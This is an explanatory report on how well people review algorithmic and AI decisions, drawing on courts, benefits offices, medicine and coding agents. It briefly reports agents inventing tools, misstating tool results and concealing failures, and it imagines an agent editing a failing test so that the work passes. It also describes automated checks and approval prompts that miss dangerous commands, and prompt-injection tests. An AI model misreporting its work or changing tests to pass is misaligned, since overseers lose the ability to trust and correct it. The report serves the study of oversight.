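A reviewer can also correct errors for some people but not for others. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for the tendency to follow algorithmic advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed.

An overall catch rate can hide this. Suppose the benefits software wrongly refuses ten immigrants and ten people born in the country, and the caseworker corrects two of the refusals of immigrants and eight of the others. Her overall catch rate is 50%, but after her review eight immigrants are still wrongly refused, compared with two people born in the country.

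Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. The first, with 605 participants, tested whether people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert, and found no sign that they did. The second, with 904 participants, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more when it fits a group stereotype. Participants showed this tendency equally with advice from an algorithm and from a human expert.

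The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands may have made civil servants unusually alert to discrimination. In that scandal, the authorities' reliance on a discriminatory algorithm had helped to cause false accusations of fraud against families. The experiment cannot show whether the scandal explains the result, or how long any such alertness would last.

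Evidence from real decisions is mixed too. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than other defendants with the same algorithmic score, and this disparity appeared in the judges' choices rather than in the algorithm. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced its tool.

### Checking the file in debt cases

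Some official decisions have an answer that a reviewer can look up. When someone sues over a debt and the defendant does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment, which may allow the creditor to take part of the defendant's wages. In California, the court must first check that a debt buyer has met a list of legal requirements, such as filing within the time limit and having proof that it owns the debt.

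The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year, and its attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. About 4% had a defect that should have prevented judgment, 10% involved a request for too much money, and 32% needed a correction before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had a defect serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none of those six.

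The researchers built an assistant that reads the case file and assesses each requirement separately. It recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows the passages it relied on, highlighted in the original document. Case files average about 55 pages, and the highlighting lets a reviewer check the date of the last payment without searching the whole file.

Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. Each student had up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 25.9% less time.

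| Average over seven requirements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Students alone | 88% |
| Assistant alone | 93% |
| Students with the assistant | 94% |

These figures are strong evidence for giving students the assistant. The case for adding a student to the assistant is weaker, because the difference between the assistant alone and the assistant with a student was only about one point and not statistically significant. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone would have avoided.

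Most of the improvement came from students wrongly rejecting fewer valid items. By a rough calculation from the published rates, these wrong rejections fell from about 145 to about 75, while missed defects fell from 22 to 14 out of 89. Court staff seem to have the opposite problem, since they reject almost nothing, so the assistant might help them in a different way.

Every student with the assistant saw both the highlighted passages and a recommendation, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The passages may explain the result, since earlier research suggests that people rely less on wrong advice when they can check the evidence for it. A third group with the passages alone would have shown whether the recommendation helped, made no difference or misled people.

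### Information, experience and freedom to disagree

Access to independent information seems to be the most reliable difference between good and bad reviewers. The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard the call and could open the family's correct records when the tool was using zeros in their place, while the officers in London had only the two faces to compare.

The 10% of bail judges who beat the algorithm also seem to have used information that it lacked. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict these judges' decisions from the data available to the algorithm, and the judges did better than the model. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances. The less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. These less accurate judges became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants after hearing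 a case in which someone on release was arrested for a serious violent crime.

The evidence on experience is less clear. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the hotline workers probably benefited from having learned to make decisions without a score, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. But the better bail judges had about as many years of experience as the others. The clearest difference in background was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Judges may learn little about their overrides from years on the bench, because they hear about the people they wrongly release but not those they wrongly detain. The law students had almost no experience of debt cases and still did well, probably because the answer was in the file.

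Reviewers need the freedom to override an algorithm in order to correct it, but that freedom is not enough. The bail judges had it, and most of them made the results worse. Outside pressure does not seem to make them use it better. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges facing a competitive election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon went back to deciding as they had before.

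Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single rule on overrides suits every judge. Following the algorithm strictly would make most judges more accurate but the best judges less accurate. A court could in principle give more discretion to judges who use it well, but it would first have to measure each judge's results, and few courts do. Green, who later surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, is more pessimistic. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them.

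Less is known about caseworkers who decide benefits claims. In *Rethinking the Loop*, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025) recommend human review of these decisions but acknowledge that existing research does not show which kind works best. Caseworkers have one advantage over bail judges because they can check a claimant's working hours, whereas judges have to predict what a defendant will do.

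## Can people review the work of chatbots and AI agents?

A radiologist or bail judge who reviews AI advice usually has one rating or recommendation to accept or reject. A chatbot might instead give a caseworker a ten-page summary of a claimant's file, and an agent might write to employers and change records before she has seen the letters or the changes. People can catch errors in such work if they have time to check it in pieces they understand. But when an agent asks them to approve a long series of mostly routine steps, they seem to catch few of the dangerous ones.

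Most of the evidence comes from programmers, who were the first to use agents widely. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions taken by its business customers' agents.

### What changes for the reviewer

Two good summaries of the same file can differ in every sentence, so the caseworker cannot simply mark a summary right or wrong. She has to judge each statement and notice what is missing. A thorough check means reading the whole file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people instead took shortcuts, treating a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. But chatbots can invent citations, and courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing them.

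An agent's later work can look right even when it rests on an early mistake. Suppose an agent reads a claimant's monthly pay of $1,200 as weekly pay. It calculates a monthly income of $5,200, finds this is over the limit, and drafts a refusal that explains the rule correctly. The caseworker can check the letter's arithmetic and the rule it applies without finding anything wrong, because the agent's only mistake was misreading the payslip. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the tasks that were still difficult for leading AI systems.

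The agent's own account of its work may not help the caseworker. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that make up tools that don't exist, misstate what a real tool returned, or conceal failures in their reports. She could compare the report with the full record of plans, actions and messages, but the agent produces that record faster than she can read it.

The reviewer is often the person who asked for the work. If the caseworker is using the agent to clear her own backlog, she will finish sooner by approving its work than by objecting to it. A colleague with no stake in the backlog would have less reason to approve.

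### One session with a coding agent

When Anthropic introduced an alternative to permission prompts for its coding agent, Claude Code, the agent by default asked the user before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Suppose a programmer at the benefits office uses an agent with similar settings to fix software that counts holiday pay twice. The session might go like this.

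| What the agent does | What the programmer sees | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes a plan | A few sentences: find the income calculation, correct it, run the tests | Whether holiday pay enters the total anywhere else |
| Reads the code | No prompt | Which files it did not read |
| Changes the calculation | The old lines beside the new ones | Which other parts of the software use this figure |
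| Runs the tests | A one-line command | Whether any test covers holiday pay |
| Edits a test that failed | The expected income changes from $1,140 to $1,080 | Which amount the benefit rules give |
| Clears old test data | A one-line command | Which database the command will reach |
| Submits the repair to colleagues | A title and a summary written by the agent | Whether the summary matches the changes |

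The one-line commands are quick to read but hard to judge. A command to clear test data is harmless if it runs on the test database and disastrous if it runs on the live one, and the text on the screen may not show which it will be. The programmer can find out by opening a settings file, but she has just approved a similar-looking prompt and sees no sign that this one is different.

The edited test is also difficult to review because the prompt doesn't show whether the agent was right to change it. The old test may have included the double counting, in which case it needed correcting. Or the agent may have made a mistake in the calculation and changed the test to match. All the tests pass afterwards in both cases, so she has to work out the claimant's income herself.

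This small repair involved six prompts. Anthropic says that such prompts ask developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

### How often do users refuse?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company attributes some of this to approval fatigue, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. But the approval rate alone is not evidence of fatigue, because an attentive user would also approve 97% of the commands if 97% were harmless.

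Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may think harder about a plan because it is easier to understand and more obviously important. They may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

An experiment with planted errors gives more direct evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its "auto mode", in which an automated check decides whether to allow each action. The published totals break down as follows.

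| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands that should have been stopped, and the automated check caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped only to 89.6%, because the testers refused just 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed.

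The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so some of the drop could be because fast clickers made up more of the group that got that far.

These figures come from the company that sells the product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake could have had consequences for them. The comparison also omits the false override rate, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones but be useless.

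Many users work without some or all of the permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts switched off. Its February study found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. This moves the user from approving actions towards being an observer, the last of the five roles described by Feng and colleagues.

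The same study found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's request to the agent's next stop.) Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may be right, but not every interruption catches an error. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using a tool for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

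Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of the actions its business customers' agents took on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on the most complex tasks, which are the hardest to check. It suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Anthropic used Claude to classify the tasks and actions, and could not see any review customers did later.

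### Twice as many changes to review

Programmers usually have a second chance to catch an agent's errors, because a developer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can review before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

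| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The company also had more active developers, so its total number of pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them rose by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 afterwards. By a rough calculation, the number with a written comment from a person rose from 39 to 65, so people did more detailed reviewing than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

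The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Some of these approvals may still have followed a careful review, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may have nothing to write. But it seems more likely that reviewers ran out of time than that all the additional code was faultless.

Reviewers do not seem to have been more lenient with AI-written code in particular. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those the company labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging.

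### What flat revert rates can show

He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. If reviewers were letting through many more bad changes, that share might have risen. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code. These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality.

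An unchanged revert rate is weaker evidence that the code was equally good, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting it. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers find and revert half of those, the revert rate is 2%. The rate is still 2% if the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% but developers find and revert only a quarter of them. Less human review could plausibly both increase the share of faulty changes and reduce the share of faults that developers find.

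By the end of the study, AI had written about 90% of the company's pull requests, many of them only months old, but code that is hard to maintain may cause trouble only when someone tries to change it a year later. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick fixes do not capture defects, service failures and maintenance problems. The merge rate is an even weaker measure of quality, since the company had changed how it decided what to merge and had begun to approve some changes automatically.

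The company is also an unusually favourable case for AI, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects. Developers chose when to start using AI, so the study cannot show exactly how much of the doubling AI caused. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5.

### How other developers review agents' work

Studies of public software projects have produced mixed findings on how closely people review AI-written changes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments than those written by people, though developers merged the agents' work faster on average. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written jointly by people and AI without explicit review.

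Part of the disagreement may come from who uses the agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Their rate was already low before such agents were in use, so AI cannot fully explain it.

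Interviews give a better idea of what people do before the final review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and identified four kinds of oversight: limiting what an agent can do before it starts, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. The developers found agent-written code difficult to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. Seventeen interviews are too few to establish how common these habits are.

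Human review can also stop a deliberate threat. In tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026, an agent submitted malicious code to a project, and the human maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected it. One rejection doesn't show how often maintainers catch such code. But maintainers have some advantages over users facing a permission prompt, because they see the finished change, can usually take their time, and often have no stake in the agent's task.

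### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem grows with use, because "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who lets an agent do the work practices it less and follows it less closely. Over time, she loses the knowledge and habits she needs to spot mistakes. As the agent improves, she also has to step in less often, so she is least prepared when it does something dangerous.

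Developers may use people's approvals to judge or train their chatbots and agents, which can create a feedback loop. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary is short and confident, training can reward short, confident summaries. Users then have even less reason to look closely at the next version's plans, and their approvals become an even less reliable guide to whether the agent did well.

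Mitchell and colleagues support parts of this argument by citing empirical evidence that people prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, that operators of automated systems lose track of what is happening, and that some doctors' skills decline after they use AI. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a chatbot, which they describe as initial evidence.

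The larger conclusion is an inference from these findings. Mitchell and colleagues describe no study that measured what share of errors the same people caught before and after months of overseeing agents. Their diagram labels the feedback loop "potential", and they report no case in which it made an agent harder to oversee. Some of their evidence about coding agents comes from the interviews with 17 developers, which Passi helped to conduct.

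Anthropic's experiment supports a weaker version of the argument. Its testers did worse after 50 prompts, but this happened within one session, so it may have been a lapse of attention that a break would fix rather than a lasting loss of skill. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupt agents more often, which does not fit the strong version well unless most of those interruptions had little to do with catching errors. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic, so the long-term effects are worth measuring.

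Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise while it works. This reply is convincing for a command that is about to delete data, but less so for a pull request, which a reviewer can examine at her own pace. Developers may well also learn which kinds of AI-written code need a second look.

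### Fewer approvals and safer actions

One response is to ask people for fewer but more important approvals. Anthropic's February study argues that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need judgement, and letting an agent finish a logical unit of work before showing all the changes together. The benefits office's programmer would then make two decisions instead of six, one on the plan and one on the finished repair. She would see the new calculation and the edited test side by side, so she might ask why both had changed.

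But by the time she saw the finished repair, the command to clear the database would already have run. Grouping decisions is therefore safe only for actions that someone can undo. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by its business customers' agents were irreversible. If agents stopped only for those, people would see about one prompt for every 125 actions. Even so, 0.8% of the nearly one million sampled actions is about 8,000, and stopping only for these depends on recognising them in advance. Claude made the estimate by judging each action separately, which can miss harm that builds up over several steps.

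Limiting what the agent can access may be safer. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, that asking people to approve every few steps will not keep them safe. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that cannot connect to the live database cannot delete it, however tired the programmer is. But some useful work needs that access.

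Automated tests can check every change in the same way, however many there are, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to include. They are also a less independent check if the agent can edit them. In the benefits office, a colleague could write the holiday pay test from the official rules before the agent starts, and the office could let the agent change the code but not the test.

### Letting another AI check first

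Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans in August 2026. In this mode, an automated check blocks actions that it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If it blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

Besides the experiment with testers, Anthropic compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The sample included only flagged sessions, so these rates do not apply to ordinary use. The automated check may not explain the whole difference, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm.

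Willison points out that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands. He also worries about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. In tests that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. Willison wants more independent confirmation before he accepts that the problem is solved.

AI checks also produce output that people have to review. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 89% checked whether AI comments were valid on the pull requests they reviewed. The paper found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling so many AI-written changes. Its interviews suggest that teams with too much to review turn to AI for help, so simply comparing teams with and without AI review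 could make the tools look worse than they are.

Anthropic still advises users to review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Because auto mode handles the routine commands, a programmer who follows this advice would see fewer prompts and might read each more carefully. But she would see dangerous commands so rarely that she might stop expecting them.

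## Why do reviewers miss errors, and what helps?

Reviewers miss an AI system's errors in two main ways. They overlook a problem because the system gave no warning (an error of omission), or they follow wrong advice despite having better information available (an error of commission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without an automated aid.

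In the experiment, described in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, 80 students steered with a joystick, watched a set of gauges and pressed a button as they passed points on a map. Half also had a computer that was meant to announce each event and recommend a response, but it missed 6 of 100 events and gave wrong instructions for another 6. The students knew that the computer could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The table shows the average numbers of correct responses, some of which were calculated by subtraction.

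| Events | Without the computer | With the computer |
|---|---|---|
| 88 where the computer was right | 71.9 | 83.0 |
| 6 where it gave no warning | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| 6 where it gave a wrong instruction | About 6 | 2.1 |
| All 100 | 83.7 | 88.7 |

Students with the computer did better overall because it was usually right. But they missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. They followed about 65% of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

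On average, participants underestimated the computer, guessing that it announced 81% of the events when it announced 94%. Those who felt that it had relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds, but this correlation does not show that the feeling caused the errors.

### Divided attention and rare errors

In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. In an earlier experiment by Parasuraman and two colleagues, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation watched the engines. They missed many of the automation's failures, especially if its reliability had stayed constant. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. A caseworker who also has to answer the phone may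 likewise miss errors that she would catch if reviewing files were her only task.

Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had participants look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. A caseworker who reviews the output of software that is 98% accurate is close to the second situation, because only one file in 50 contains an error.

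### Starting from the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may stay too close to it when forming her own judgement. Psychologists call this anchoring. In an experiment Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what share of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

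Unlike the wheel's number, which had nothing to do with the United Nations, an AI's answer is usually informative, so it is reasonable for a reviewer to give it some weight. The problem is giving it too much. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which people anchored more on AI advice when they had less time.

### The cost of disagreeing

Beck and colleagues tested whether people accept more errors when correcting them takes effort. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. All participants could mark a figure as incorrect, but half then had to enter the right one.

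Reviewers who had to enter the right figure made fewer corrections. They missed more of the AI's errors but also wrongly rejected fewer of its correct answers. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but there was no difference in a statistical model that included other characteristics.

A little extra effort lowered both the catch rate and the false override rate in the break-even formula. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the results were wrong, so missed errors reduced accuracy more than usual. Even so, accuracy did not fall, so the same changes in the two rates would raise it with an AI that was right nine times out of ten. The benefits office might still not want more missed errors in return for fewer false overrides, because a missed error can leave a claimant without money. Its caseworker also has to justify each disagreement in writing, which takes much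 more effort than typing a number.

Lack of effort cannot have been the only reason participants missed errors. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but most participants did not answer the survey about their attitudes.

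### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explains how automation in industrial plants and aircraft can make the human operator's job harder.

1. Designers consider people unreliable, so they automate as much of the work as they can.
2. The operator keeps the tasks they could not automate, which are often the hardest, and has to take over when the system fails.
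3. She does the work by hand less often, so her skill declines. She also learns less about how the process behaves, because people learn this by acting and seeing the results.
4. In the meantime, she has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly.
5. If the designers chose the computer because it decides better than she does, she may have no good way to tell whether its decisions are right.

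Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in. The problem may also stay hidden for years if the operators learned the job before it was automated.

Suppose the benefits software handles all the ordinary claims and leaves the caseworker with those from people who are separated but share a house and a business. She can judge these because she has decided thousands of simpler claims, but her successor will not have had that practice. Mitchell and colleagues are similarly concerned that people who learn a task with AI agents may never develop the skill to check the agents' work.

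### Do doctors lose skill after working with AI?

The best-known test of this idea in medicine is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025). It examined records from four Polish clinics that introduced AI in late 2021 to detect growths, then switched it on for some days and off for others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the AI arrived with 648 done without it in the three months afterwards. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

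Before doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the patients they examined without the AI. This drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The study is observational, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested to Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the heavier workload might have caused the drop. The new patients may also have differed in ways the records did not show.

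Another reason for doubt is that detection was also lower in the colonoscopies with AI. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% earlier, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Detection could have fallen both with and without AI because the new patients had fewer adenomas, or because doctors had lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it.

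Budzyń and colleagues argue that the passage of time is an unlikely explanation, because such experienced doctors would not change much in a few months. The same reasoning makes it harder to believe that they forgot how to find adenomas. As Budzyń and colleagues suggest, the doctors may instead have become less attentive on days without AI. More practice would help them regain lost skill but might do little to make them more attentive.

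Sánchez found no other study with direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill after using AI. However, in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

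| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. This is somewhat reassuring, but the study was not randomised either and was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland.

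### Should the reviewer decide first?

One way to prevent anchoring is to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first may therefore raise both the catch rate and the false override rate.

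Delaying good advice can also make it less useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which suggestions made doctors more accurate if they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but hardly helped if they came later. Asking caseworkers to decide first helps an office most when its software is unreliable, because caseworkers might reject too much good advice from very accurate software.

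### Do explanations help?

To test different kinds of explanation, Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: one diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list of five did not significantly improve accuracy.

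However, GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave one diagnosis with little explanation (75%). When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was either right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. This analysis excluded many of the cases where AI help mattered most, and another analysis that adjusted for the AI's correctness still favoured the reasoning.

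Step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help radiologists catch errors. They followed a wrong diagnosis about 30% of the time with it, and 25% to 31% of the time with little or no explanation. They did worse with a list of five diagnoses, following a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Seeing five named diagnoses may make it harder to think of a sixth. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists.

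### Training and reminders

Training seems to help more with wrong advice than with missing warnings. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the flight task again with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.6 of the computer's 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 for students with the usual training. But they missed just as many events when the computer gave no warning.

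Simpler measures did not significantly reduce students' errors: telling them that they must verify every instruction, displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction, or adding a second crew member.

A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but when a warning is missing, she has no reason to look at one gauge rather than another. Alberdi (2009) cautions that training and new procedures do not address all the causes of behaviour that looks like over-reliance. In the benefits office, a caseworker who understands automation bias still cannot tell which of 900 unflagged files contains a mistake.

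### Planted errors

The office could measure the caseworker's catch rate by planting known errors among her files and correcting them before any letters went out. The software's own errors may be too rare to give a precise estimate. If the office planted 100 errors over several months and she caught half of them, the 95% confidence interval for her catch rate would be about 40% to 60%.

The planted errors would have to resemble the real ones. Participants in the study by Beck and colleagues were much better at catching spelling and digit errors than mistakes about rules. An office that planted only misread digits could therefore conclude that its reviewers were excellent even if they missed most of the software's mistakes about benefit rules.

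Planted errors might also keep reviewers alert. In further experiments in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. The practice also made people more willing to report a target, so planted errors could lead reviewers to reject more correct answers.

Seeing an AI's errors without feedback may do little to help reviewers catch later ones. Beck and colleagues showed half of their participants three wrong AI answers at the start and the other half three correct ones. The two groups did not differ meaningfully in how many errors they caught later.

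### Fewer files and more time

Sending the caseworker only the doubtful claims can turn a net loss from review into a gain. Errors are also more common in these files, which might help her keep expecting them. But by Bainbridge's argument, the caseworker may get out of practice because she would see few ordinary claims. The office could add some unflagged files at random, which would give her practice and help the office estimate how many errors the flags miss. The Swedish mammography trial tested selective second reading, but not whether it affected radiologists' skills over time.

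The evidence for lighter caseloads is less direct. The engine-monitoring experiment suggests that removing other tasks can help. In Beck and colleagues' statistical models, people who took longer caught more errors but also wrongly rejected more correct answers. They chose their own pace, so they may have been more cautious to begin with. To test whether extra time helps, the office could randomly assign caseworkers four or eight minutes per file, then compare their catch rates and false override rates.

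### Accountability for the process

The office could judge the caseworker by whether her decisions turned out to be right or by whether she followed a sound process, such as opening the payslip before signing. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are more likely to think carefully when they are held accountable for the process than when they are held accountable for the result. They were writing about judgement in general, not people who review AI.

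Studies of automation give mixed evidence on whether accountability reduces errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. That experiment did not compare accountability for the process with accountability for the result.

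Some pilots also remembered seeing information that had not been there. A caseworker could therefore sincerely say that she had checked a payslip when she had not. If the office wants to hold her responsible for following a process, a record of which documents she opened would be better evidence than her signature or her memory.

### What effective oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) combines many of these causes in a framework for effective oversight, which it defines as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework has three conditions for monitoring a system and two for intervening.

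| Condition | In the benefits office | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
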